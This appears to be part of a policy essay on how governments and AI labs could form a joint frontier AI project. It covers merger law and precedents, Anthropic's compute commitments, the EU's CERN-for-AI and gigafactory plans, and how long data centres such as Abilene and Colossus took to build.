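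Revenue shares are a sensible way to pay for shared know-how because the partners don't have to agree on its value in advance. But the incentives are circular. Labs will join if they expect good revenue, customers will sign if they expect the best models, and the consortium can have the best models only if leading labs join. The bonus for early members is meant to solve this problem. In 2024 the organisers had begun talks with three of the top five AI labs but were still looking for early investments of $50,000 to $300,000. Governments would probably have to commit the first few billion dollars before any leading lab took the offer seriously.

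### Airbus built an aircraft before it became a company

*Public AI is the new multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan, 2025) proposes cooperation on AI like that behind Airbus, which European governments created in the 1970s to compete with Boeing. Airbus is also useful evidence about mergers, because its members worked together for three decades before they formed a single company.

France and West Germany agreed in May 1969 to build an airliner, the A300. Airbus Industrie, the consortium that sold it, formed in December 1970. The British government had withdrawn in 1969, but the British manufacturer Hawker Siddeley stayed on to make the wings. Spain's CASA joined in 1971 and British Aerospace in 1979.

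The consortium coordinated the work and dealt with airlines, while its members kept their own factories and engineers. This loose arrangement was enough to build the A300, which first flew in October 1972, 22 months after the consortium was founded, and entered airline service in 1974. A joint AI project could similarly leave researchers with their existing employers, at least for its first model.

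The arrangement later caused trouble because each member owned a share of Airbus and also sold parts to it, so members had a reason to charge high prices and keep their true costs private. AI companies that supplied compute to a joint project would have the same reason. The French, German and Spanish members merged in 2000, and Airbus became a single company in 2001.

Even that did not fully unite the engineers. In 2006 Airbus discovered that wiring from Hamburg did not fit the A380s being assembled in Toulouse. The two sites had been using different versions of the same design software, and the mistake helped delay the aircraft by almost two years.

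Training a model would probably expose such differences sooner. One company can build a wing and another a tail if they agree on how the parts will fit, but engineers on a large training run have to work on much of the same code and debug it together. A joint AI team would need common tools from the start, even if its members worked for different companies.

### Google's internal merger

Google merged its two main AI labs much faster. It had started Google Brain in-house in California and bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google combined them as Google DeepMind. The new lab released its first Gemini models on 6 December, less than eight months later, and the largest version in February 2024.

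The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind is close to a best case. The teams had already begun working together on Gemini and used the same company's chips. Because they had the same owner, nobody had to negotiate a price or ask a competition authority for permission. Separate companies would have to do both before merging, and would then need perhaps another eight months to produce a model.

Even within Google, the two labs had never worked together easily. DeepMind had spent years seeking more independence from its owner, but the talks failed in 2021. Each lab had its own large language models and training methods, so the merged organisation had to choose between competing projects. Google was still moving other model-building teams into the merged organisation a year after the merger.

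SpaceX's takeover of xAI in 2026 is an even weaker guide to persuading rivals to merge, because Elon Musk controlled both companies.

### What a compulsory merger would need

A US president cannot order AI companies to merge without authority from Congress. In April 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, that he had no power to do so without Congress. The Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to fill government orders first, which might help a joint project get chips, but it does not allow the president to transfer the company to a new owner.

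Congress would therefore have to pass a law that named the companies, set up a way to value them, and settled whether a body partly controlled by foreign governments could own what it took. Other governments would have to act on data centres and subsidiaries in their countries. Opponents would sue, and a court could stop the transfer while it considered the case.

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for property that the government takes, and courts normally use its market value. Taking only a company's weights and training methods would not avoid this requirement, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Constitution can protect trade secrets as property. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026. A project that acquired several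 leading companies would have to pay for the others as well.

The cost of a compulsory purchase would also depend on the date used to value the shares. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on the first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). For a company of that size, a 17% change is worth more than $200 billion. News of the purchase would itself move the price, so the law would need to set a valuation date, and shareholders would argue about it.

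Taking temporary control of the companies would avoid the cost of buying them. The US government took over the railways in December 1917, paid their owners annual compensation based on past earnings, and gave them back in March 1920. Past earnings would be a poor basis for compensating the owners of an AI company. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. Its owners would want payment for the growth they expected to lose.

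Governments also could not take control by quietly buying shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can elect most of the board. A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so someone who bought every ordinary share would still be in a minority. This structure could make a voluntary merger easier, because a few founders and trustees would have most of the influence over it. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its social purpose alongside shareholders' interests, which would help its directors defend a merger at less than the highest price.

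The staff would still have to agree. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour, and California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most non-compete agreements. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within three days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman soon returned. If a government merged two labs against their researchers' wishes, it might own the models but lose most of the people who could improve them.

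The joint project would therefore need to make offers before the law took effect. People would want to know who their manager would be, where they would live, what they could publish and what would replace their shares. Harnessing AI Risk Initiative suggests that a democratic mission would attract researchers, and cites the people who left DeepMind for OpenAI, and then OpenAI for Anthropic, because they preferred the new lab's mission. But those people chose their new employer, and some of them might dislike a government laboratory as much as the company they left.

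### The bills a joint project could inherit

AI companies often use computers owned by other firms, so a joint project that took over a lab would take on contracts with many years of payments left. In its filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported future commitments of about $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure.

Eight days later the figure had risen to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026 and about half of the total by the end of 2030. Most of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. Some agreements may require payment even for unused capacity.

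Contract conditions or cancellation rights apply to $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). That leaves about $682 billion without them. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

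Investors who valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion already knew about these commitments and expected its revenue to cover them, so the sums can't simply be added to the purchase price as debt. At the third-quarter rate, that revenue would be about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the commitments due in the first 12 months. If the joint project stopped selling products to do only research, it would lose this revenue and still have to meet the commitments.

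Anthropic would have some time to adjust. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised another $81.3 billion in its share sale. With no revenue and no other expenses, Anthropic could cover the listed commitments with this money for a little over two years, if payments after the first year were spread evenly up to 2030. Salaries would shorten that time, and lenders might withdraw the credit.

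Individual contracts would cause different problems. The details in the first two columns come from *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a commentary in which capefearadvisors pieced them together mostly from other companies' disclosures.

| Supplier | Terms | Difficulty for a joint project |
|---|---|---|
| **SpaceX** | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with 90 days' notice from either side | A rival AI developer could withdraw the computers in three months |
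| **TeraWulf** | 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, arriving in 2027 and 2028 | Members would be tied to one site for two decades |
| **A company that owns Google-made chips** | Leases them to Anthropic and carries about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of it guaranteed by Broadcom | Lenders and Broadcom would ask who now stood behind the rent |
| **CoreWeave** | Several years, reportedly worth $6.8 billion | The project would need to find out which terms survived a change of owner |

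Long leases can also help a new project. Data centre capacity is scarce, and a 20-year lease on a site with enough electricity could save the project's members years of planning. But governments normally approve spending for a year or a few years at a time, and suppliers would want guarantees that lasted as long as the leases. A treaty could give those guarantees only if finance ministries had agreed to them during the negotiation.

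Taking over only part of a company would reduce these obligations. The joint project could license the models, rent some of the computers and borrow a team, leaving the company with its customers and most of its leases. The contract route in Forethought's draft has the same advantage. But the company would remain a possible competitor, so the project would need rules about what the borrowed staff could take back with them.

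### What can move in weeks

Weights are the easiest thing to transfer. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in under half an hour. But Brundage's first step is meant to slow such transfers, so that no weights leave a secure site without a visible series of decisions by many people. The partners would need to choose where to store a shared model before they secured it.

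Copying code is just as quick, but using it takes longer. Engineers often write it for particular chips, and a team that uses Nvidia's chips can't run software written for Google's without changing it. The receiving team also needs to know which settings were deliberate and which were accidental. It would work much faster with a few of the original engineers there to help.

A company can give the joint project access to chips without moving them. It can reserve part of a data centre and create accounts for the project's engineers, if its contract with the data centre's owner allows this. Taylor and Tan report that an international coalition of AI labs and cloud providers pooled compute for Apertus, an open-source project built in Switzerland. A frontier training run needs far more compute, and its chips usually have to exchange data very quickly, so ten small contributions in different countries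 would be less useful than one large one.

Trust between the companies takes longer to build than any of this. Companies have withheld know-how even from evaluators they invited in, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report. If they let competitors test their models, as in Brundage's second step, they would get some experience of sharing secrets before much depended on it. A small joint team could begin that work while lawyers were still working out the merger. Its members could stay on their companies' payrolls, as Airbus engineers did, and the project could see who worked well together before asking anyone to change employer.

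## European plans for a new laboratory

Europe has very few companies that already know how to build frontier models, so European plans mostly involve starting a new laboratory rather than merging companies. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does, and a "CERN for AI" became part of EU policy. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, then worked out what a full laboratory would cost and how the EU could found it.

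### What €31.5 billion would buy

*CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a European laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" to match the leading companies' computing power by 2026. Each contains two B200 AI chips, and a B200 does roughly 2.5 times as much work as an H100, so the total would equal about a million H100s. The EU's eight public supercomputers had some 32,000 AI chips between them at the time, most of them older types.

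The superchips would be on at most five campuses, because splitting them among all the member states would slow training too much. Even one of five campuses, with 40,000 superchips, could train models like those the leading companies were then developing. The researchers could work elsewhere, in a city where they would want to live.

The cost estimate can be rebuilt from the assumptions that Juijn and colleagues give:

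| Item | Assumption | Three-year cost (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Superchips | 200,000 at €65,000 each | 13.00 |
| Links between chips | 28% of the chip price within racks, plus 15% between racks | 5.59 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 470 megawatts at €14 million each | 6.58 |
| Electricity | 470 megawatts × 80% use × 1.25 for cooling and other overheads × 26,280 hours, at €0.07 per kilowatt-hour | 0.86 |
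| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | 4.50 |
| Maintenance and administration | Lump sum | 1.00 |
| **Total** | | **31.53** |

Their chart shows more for electricity (€1.5 billion) and less for links (€5 billion), but the total is the same. They round it to a range of €30–35 billion.

About 80% of the money would go on computers and buildings, most of it before anyone could train a model, so this laboratory could not start with less than 3% of its expected budget, as CERN's provisional council could. Juijn and colleagues thought it unrealistic to take such a sum from the existing EU budget. They suggested that member states borrow together, as they did during the pandemic, or that the Commission, governments and companies each contribute.

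Renting chips from foreign cloud companies would have avoided much of this early spending. Juijn and colleagues thought it risky, because it would bring the same dependency and security problems that Europe already has with its chip supply. Buying chips from Nvidia would only partly solve this, since the US government controls their export. But a laboratory could keep using chips it had already installed, whereas a foreign cloud provider could suddenly cut off its access.

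They also pointed out that if the research failed, the laboratory could rent its computers to companies and universities. That would recover some of the money, but the laboratory would soon need billions more to replace its chips, which last four years on average according to CFG's next report.

### A regulation instead of a treaty

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) recommends a Joint Undertaking as the laboratory's legal form. This is a type of EU body through which the EU, governments and companies pay for research together. The EU's member governments create one by adopting a regulation that the Commission has proposed. National parliaments do not have to ratify it, so the project would skip a step that took CERN 15 months.

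A Joint Undertaking can also accept private money, earn income from its results and set its own salaries. For CFG, the non-profit The Good Lobby compared this model with five others, including CERN's, and found it the best fit.

The main evidence for its speed is EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys the EU's public supercomputers. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, it was operational ten months after the Commission proposed it, but by then it had only been legally established. The Commission ran it until September 2020, and its first supercomputer, Vega in Slovenia, opened in April 2021, 39 months after the proposal. EuroHPC also adopted the EU's restrictive staff rules and struggled to recruit specialists. At the end of 2023 it had 36 employees. Petropoulos and colleagues want the AI laboratory to avoid those rules, as it would need to do to hire 3,000 people.

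The founders would include the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada as well as EU countries. London, Zurich and Toronto are major centres of AI research. All three countries already take part in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which could help them join quickly. However, only EU governments would vote on the founding regulation, so the other founders would have to agree terms with the Commission before the vote or accept the terms they were given.

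Countries could join later as full or partial members. Full members would pay more, vote and have access to sensitive research, while partial members would have access only to less sensitive work. An existing member would guide each applicant through the application. Strategic decisions such as expansion would need a large majority of all full members and a large majority of the founders. A small group could therefore begin without first agreeing terms for everyone else. Members could suspend or expel a country that passed on technology without permission, a power that many international organisations lack.

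The laboratory would work alongside existing companies without absorbing them. Companies could advise its board but would have no vote. Teams at universities and companies would do much of the research, on the model of DARPA, the US defence research agency. A programme director would have three months to refine a plan and then five to seven years to carry it out, with wide freedom to hire partners and award grants. In-house teams would handle sensitive work and the largest models.

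Companies could also pay for particular programmes in return for some of the rights, or license the laboratory's models and build products on them. This should please European firms such as Mistral, a model developer in Paris, because the laboratory would normally supply them with models and not sell to customers itself. But if a model were too dangerous for anyone else to hold its weights, the laboratory would sell access to it and compete with these firms directly.

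### How soon the laboratory could have opened

Together, the two CFG reports contain enough detail to build a month-by-month schedule, though neither includes one. Juijn and colleagues wanted leaders appointed first, competitive computers by 2026 and a budget running from 2025 to 2028. Petropoulos and colleagues add the ten months for the legal form and the three months for each programme plan.

If the Commission had proposed the laboratory in February 2025, just after the second report appeared, and had moved as fast as it did with EuroHPC, the laboratory would have come into existence in December 2025 and approved its first programmes in March 2026. That would have left it nine months to meet the 2026 target.

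The computers could hardly have been ready by then. The EU now allows up to 18 months for the first, much smaller phase of its new AI data centres. If the laboratory had signed its contracts in December 2025 and also needed 18 months, its computers would have been ready in June 2027. To meet the 2026 target, someone would have had to order chips and find sites before the laboratory legally existed. COMSAT did this for Intelsat, but neither CFG plan assigns the job to anyone.

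Security could have added further delay. Juijn and colleagues wanted the sensitive part of the laboratory to meet RAND's security level SL3 from the start and higher levels as its models became more valuable. SL3 is below the levels meant to stop a determined state. Starting there would save time, but a foreign intelligence service might then get the first models almost as soon as the members did.

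### Pooling the computers of middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) set out a broader plan in November 2025. It was written by 29 people, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and several members of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative. The paper is aimed at countries that have AI researchers, data and computers but can't stay at the frontier alone. These countries can rely on American or Chinese AI, which leaves them open to pressure, or limit their use of it and fall behind. The paper calls for them to build frontier models together.

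By one estimate, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, China 231,000 and the other G7 countries 79,000 combined. These counts must leave out a lot, since Microsoft alone was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million AI chips by the end of 2024. If they leave out a similar share in each country, the United States still had about 14 times as much compute as the rest of the G7.

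The plan would pool public computers that exist or that governments have promised. Germany's JUPITER has 24,000 AI chips, and France's Alice Recoque was due in 2026. Abecassis and colleagues also assumed that five EU "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, would each deliver at least 100,000 chips by 2027. Together they would have at least 500,000 chips, about 20 times as many as JUPITER, so the plan's timing depends on them.

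The partners would need to keep investing, because the cost of staying at the frontier rises every year. Abecassis and colleagues start from a cost of $480 million for the leading training run of 2025 and multiply it by 2.4 each year, which gives $6.6 billion in 2028. They project that the cost of the leading computing cluster will rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion over the same period. They warn that these figures are unreliable. The estimates for training runs may well be too high, since Kaplan has said that outsiders usually overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models take.

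Unlike CFG, they accept that the partnership could begin by renting chips. They would move away from renting as soon as possible, because a foreign provider could copy data, tamper with a model or withdraw its machines during a dispute. But renting would allow the first training run to start before new data centres are built. The partners could use the rented chips to build up a team and its methods, then move the work to their own sites.

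To find that team, Abecassis and colleagues would "call home" researchers who have left. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. This is weak evidence of how many would move, because the count includes people who may have lived in California for decades, and citations reflect famous old papers more than recent experience of training large models.

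Good salaries, large computers and a responsible mission might attract some leading researchers. But Abecassis and colleagues also cite Meta, which had plenty of chips and data and still struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it lacked enough of these researchers. A public laboratory could have the same shortage, and fewer chips as well.

### What happened to the gigafactories

Von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025 at an AI summit in Paris, together with a €20 billion fund. By June, 76 groups had expressed interest. The Commission planned to invite formal bids in the last quarter of the year but missed that date by at least seven months.

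One reason was that the founding regulation of EuroHPC, which would run the competition, did not yet cover gigafactories. Governments adopted the necessary change on 16 January 2026, eleven months after the announcement. Giving this existing Joint Undertaking a new task took slightly longer than the ten months CFG cites for creating one, although the two periods are not quite comparable because the ten months begin with a formal proposal.

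The call opened on 30 July 2026 for seven sites, two more than Abecassis and colleagues had assumed. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* attributes the increase to the strong interest in 2025. Bids were due on 12 November, but on 22 October Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that none had arrived and that Brussels had moved the deadline to 3 December, a further delay of three weeks. Companies often submit complicated bids at the last moment, so the lack of early bids does not prove that nobody wanted to build.

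| Step | Date | Months since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | February 2025 | 0 |
| Expressions of interest | June 2025 | 4 |
| Change in the law | January 2026 | 11 |
| Call for tenders | July 2026 | 17 |
| Revised deadline for bids | December 2026 | 22 |
| Target for first operation | Mid-2028 | 40 |

The last date, from Andrei Stan (2026) in *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*, applies only to the first and smaller of two phases.

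EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets these minimum sizes and EU contributions for each site:

| | Four medium sites | Three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| **Phase 1: chips** | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| **Phase 1: EU money** | €100 million | €200 million |
| **Phase 2: total chips** | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| **Phase 2: further EU money** | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

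National governments must contribute at least as much money as the EU. After signing a contract, a consortium has up to 18 months to get the first phase running. Public bodies then pay for computing time over five years. The second phase must be ready within 12 months of the EU securing the money for it, but the EU cannot commit that money until its next seven-year budget begins in 2028.

Reports of the funding vary widely because some count only committed money and others include money that may follow. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) gives the public total as €10 billion, while Alina Maria Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (2026) puts the committed amount at only about €1 billion. The EU has committed €1 billion for the first phase and might add €4 billion for the second. Matching national money would bring the total to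 €10 billion. The Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private investors, according to the Associated Press article.

### How late the gigafactories are

Abecassis and colleagues expected full-size gigafactories by 2027. Even if they meant the end of that year and the Commission meets its mid-2028 target, the first phase will be at least six months late. That target is also tight, because the new deadline for bids is in December 2026, which leaves 18 months to choose winners, sign contracts and build.

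If EuroHPC signed contracts in June 2027 and builders used all 18 months, the first phase would open in December 2028. The second phase might take until December 2029, which would make the full-size sites two years late. At best, they would be about one year late, but only if the EU released the second-phase money in January 2028 and builders worked on both phases at once.

The sites will also open with fewer chips than Abecassis and colleagues expected. The first-phase minimums total 220,000 (4 × 25,000 + 3 × 40,000), less than half of the 500,000 they expected. The full minimum is 600,000. The tender counts chips in H100 equivalents, so a builder could meet a requirement for 100,000 with about 40,000 B200s.

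CFG's laboratory would have had more compute than all seven gigafactories combined at their minimum full size. The sites may well be larger, since the tender normally requires enough electricity at full size to run far more of the newest chips than the minimum. But private investors would have to pay most of the cost.

Those investors would also decide how most of the machines are used. EuroHPC describes public bodies as anchor customers, early buyers whose orders make the investment safer. The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of a site's spending on computing equipment. Large customers could include American cloud companies, which could run their share without following all the rules that keep the core site under European control. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that this part of the plan is risky.

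A joint laboratory would therefore be one of many tenants. Under the tender, operators would give public customers a single large block of chips, for jobs such as training a big model, only on a best-efforts basis and by mutual agreement. A laboratory that needed 40,000 chips for a month might have to wait until commercial tenants could spare them.

The research side of von der Leyen's promise has so far been much smaller. In November 2025 the Commission launched a pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, with €107 million from Horizon Europe. RAISE is a network that helps scientists use AI and find computing time, data and training. Its budget is about a third of one percent of what CFG proposed, and would buy about 1,600 superchips if spent on nothing else.

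The joint frontier laboratory that European countries plan to open in 2027 is a more serious attempt, but its initial funding is only about 3% of CFG's figure. It will also open about a year before the first gigafactory, so it will have to rent chips or borrow time on existing public supercomputers. CFG considered that option risky, but it is now probably the only way to start on time.

### Whether a newcomer can catch up

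A single training run may be less of an obstacle than these budgets suggest. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, a run of 10^26 FLOP, more than most Claude models of 2026 needed, takes about 28 million chip-hours. JUPITER could finish it in seven weeks if it ran nothing else, or in fourteen weeks if the chips ran at half that speed. At an assumed rental price of €2 per chip-hour, the run would cost €56 million at full speed or €111 million at half speed, which even RAISE's budget might barely cover.

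Working out what to train is much more expensive, because companies first test many methods at a smaller scale. Excluding staff, CFG's budget is about €9 billion a year, or roughly $10 billion at the July 2026 exchange rate. Anthropic spent nearly as much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The formula that Tadepalli borrowed from Greenblatt gives a rough estimate of the effect. With as many researchers as Anthropic and a quarter of its research compute, the laboratory would improve its methods at about 54% (0.25^0.45) of Anthropic's rate. To keep pace, it would need about three times as much research labour as Anthropic. The real gap could be smaller, because Anthropic uses some of its chips to serve customers. It could also widen quickly, because Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year.

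Juijn and colleagues, writing for CFG, largely accept that Europe would lose a contest on these terms, because American companies have more experience, years of secret improvements and better computers. They propose that the laboratory run three to ten research programmes on approaches that companies neglect, such as systems that can be proven to stay within set limits. They think companies mostly copy one another, so a public laboratory that tried something different might find a way to build trustworthy AI that no company was looking for.

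Petropoulos and colleagues point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that came close to the frontier with relatively few resources. Abecassis and colleagues add the example of Mistral and argue that a project without shareholders could concentrate on reliability, which hospitals and governments will pay for. Both companies show that a newcomer with a good team can get close to the leaders. They are weaker evidence that a project run by governments could do the same, because they could hire and change direction without needing approval from a dozen countries.

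The neglected methods the laboratory would bet on may also take too long to develop. Petropoulos and colleagues would be satisfied if one programme in ten reached its goal, which is reasonable for ambitious research. But programmes would last five to seven years, so those that began in 2027 would end between 2032 and 2034. If one succeeded, the laboratory would still have to apply the method to a frontier-size model. Companies could adopt the method too, and they would have more chips to run it on.

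A new laboratory could catch up with the leading developers more easily than it could overtake them. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that models with published weights trail the best closed models by as little as three months in some abilities, but by more than six months overall. Juijn and colleagues suggest that if such models stay near the frontier, the laboratory should build on them rather than repeat the work. It could then begin safety research or specialised training in its first weeks, without waiting for a gigafactory.

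Abecassis and colleagues doubt that this would work for long. The American and Chinese governments may stop companies from publishing models that could help someone make weapons, leaving the followers with old ones. The gap would also grow if AI could do the work of the best AI researchers, because a leading company could use its strongest model internally before anyone else had access to it. They present this as a reason to start now, but it is also a reason to doubt that a laboratory starting in 2027 or 2028 could catch up, since Anthropic has already reported that AI is automating more of its research.

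How much it matters to be behind the leading companies depends on the laboratory's purpose. A European model six months behind the best would still give hospitals and ministries a system that no foreign company could switch off, and governments would employ people who understood the technology they regulate. Those are good reasons to build the laboratory. However, a laboratory six months behind could slow down only its own work, so it would not be the cautious leader that Brundage wants. To create such a leader, European governments would need a contract or a merger with one of the leading companies.

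## How long large AI computing sites take to build

Even with money and staff, a joint AI project would need somewhere to train its first model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 100,000 AI chips running in Memphis about four months after work began, but it started with an empty factory and brought in its own generators. In Abilene, Texas, where builders started with open land, a slightly larger first cluster took 16 months. Renting computers can take a few weeks if the owner has enough to spare.

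### Abilene, from open land to a million chips

Abilene is the main site of Stargate, a $500 billion programme of data centres for OpenAI. Crusoe develops the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The research group Epoch AI tracks such sites using satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reports that workers began clearing land on 31 May 2024.

The developer also needed a power supply and an air permit for gas turbines. Abilene already had a 200-megawatt substation, enough for the first two of eight buildings. While the first buildings were going up, builders added a much larger substation and ten gas turbines. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that developers like gas power because it is fairly cheap, available all day and fairly quick to build.

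Crusoe began constructing the first two buildings in September 2024, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. By late June 2025, the first was almost finished and had its chillers, which keep the chips from overheating. Oracle started delivering racks of chips that month. Installing about 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips took roughly three more months.

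Engineers then have to connect the chips so that they can all work on one model, and find the faulty ones. Even a working cluster breaks down often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At Abilene, Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished from above in March 2026, but Epoch AI thinks they needed another two months to become fully operational. For sites with less evidence, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation.

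Building 1 was fully operational around 26 September 2025. The other seven followed in overlapping steps, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened in November 2026, 29 months after the start. The whole site has the computing power of about 1.02 million H100s and cost about $31 billion.

A joint project would not have to wait for all eight buildings. Building 1 has the computing power of 127,000 H100s. At half its top speed, it could finish the 10^26 FLOP run in 18 days, while Germany's JUPITER would take fourteen weeks. But Building 1 alone cost about $3.9 billion, more than three times the initial funding of the planned European laboratory.

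### How xAI went faster

xAI built Colossus inside a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, so it did not have to lay foundations or put up walls. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* boasts that others had told the company to expect 24 months and that it needed only 122 days. That holds up well. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts 131 days between the first visible work, on 24 April 2024, and the day 100,000 chips were running.

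The factory's electricity supply was only 8 megawatts. In July 2024 the city's utility agreed to raise it to 50, and xAI built a substation itself in 97 days, according to Infrastructure Research's *The Factory That Changed Everything*. But the chips and servers needed 139 megawatts by September, and the regional power authority did not approve a 150-megawatt supply until November. Mobile gas generators supplied the difference. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that Colossus started up four months after the first generators arrived.

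xAI's use of temporary turbines as a shortcut was unpopular. The company argued that they needed no permit in their first year, and it received one only in July 2025. An environmental group appealed against the permit. A project run by a dozen governments could hardly start by relying on a disputed reading of its host country's pollution law.

For Colossus 2, also in Memphis, xAI bought a warehouse and a former power station across the border in Mississippi. The power station still had its high-voltage lines. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests the company may have put its turbines in Mississippi to get approval sooner. The first 110,000 Blackwell chips were online by October 2025, less than eight months after land clearing began.

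Chip counts in this table are in H100 equivalents. IT power is the power the chips and servers can draw. Cooling and other equipment add another 20–50%.

| | Colossus | Colossus 2 | Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work began** | April 2024 | February 2025 | May 2024 |
| **First large cluster** | September 2024 | October 2025 | September 2025 |
| **Months taken** | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| **Chips in first cluster** | 100,000 | 278,000 | 127,000 |
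| **Latest chip count** | 276,000 | 1,475,000 | 1,019,000 |
| **Latest IT power (megawatts)** | 340 | 1,246 | 824 |

### Promised dates and achieved ones

Companies choose the date from which they count construction time. SpaceX, xAI's new owner, says in its share prospectus (*S-1/A*) that the first cluster of Colossus 2 took 91 days, but Epoch AI's start and end dates are 233 days apart. SpaceX probably started counting later, perhaps when the building was ready for computers. xAI also says it doubled the first Colossus in 92 days. Together with the 122 days for the original build, that makes 214 days, but xAI's own timeline shows the expansion finished 276 days after groundbreaking.

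Claims about size need checking too. When Musk announced in early 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), satellite pictures showed cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Crusoe announced in September 2025 that the two buildings in Abilene's first phase were live, but Epoch AI thinks the second was not fully operational until December.

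Satellite evidence also has weaknesses. Epoch AI warns that a site's true cooling capacity could be twice or half its estimate, although its estimates were almost exactly right in the two cases it could check. In April 2026 it halved its figure for Abilene after Oracle disclosed how much was running, according to a correction to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast when five sites would reach 1 gigawatt of total power, including cooling. Epoch AI's data from a year later show how accurate those forecasts were. The total power ranges for Fayetteville and Prometheus are their IT power plus 20–50%.

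| Site | Forecast for 1 gigawatt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic and Amazon, New Carlisle** | January 2026 | Above 1 gigawatt by November 2026 |
| **Colossus 2** | February 2026 | Between April and June 2026 |
| **Microsoft, Fayetteville, near Atlanta** | March 2026 | Still short in November, at about 760–950 megawatts |
| **Meta, Prometheus** | May 2026 | Borderline in November, at about 810–1,010 megawatts |
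| **Abilene** | July 2026 | About November 2026 |

Experienced companies were already building all five sites, and the forecasts covered less than a year, but at least three were months late. Epoch AI had estimated that sites would take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt. The shortest time was xAI's 12-month plan for Colossus 2, which took 13 to 16 months. Abilene took about 29 months.

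### What would slow a newcomer in late 2026

The companies with the best record have also reserved much of the supply. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists agreements for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and another 5 from Google and Broadcom, though the Google and Broadcom supply does not start until 2027. Stargate's seven American sites should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029 and would then hold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, as much AI compute as the world had at the end of 2025.

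Chip factories cannot quickly make up the difference. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, AI developers once rented the few chips they needed, then had to negotiate for tens of thousands, and now depend on new data centres and chip factories. Factory space is scarcer than money. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, invested about $150 billion over five years, and Dwarkesh calculates in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* that Nvidia's earnings for 2025 alone could have paid for the last three years of that.

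AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In October 2025, SK Hynix said it had already sold everything it would make in 2026. Governments ordering now would be bidding for whatever the three companies had not yet promised to others.

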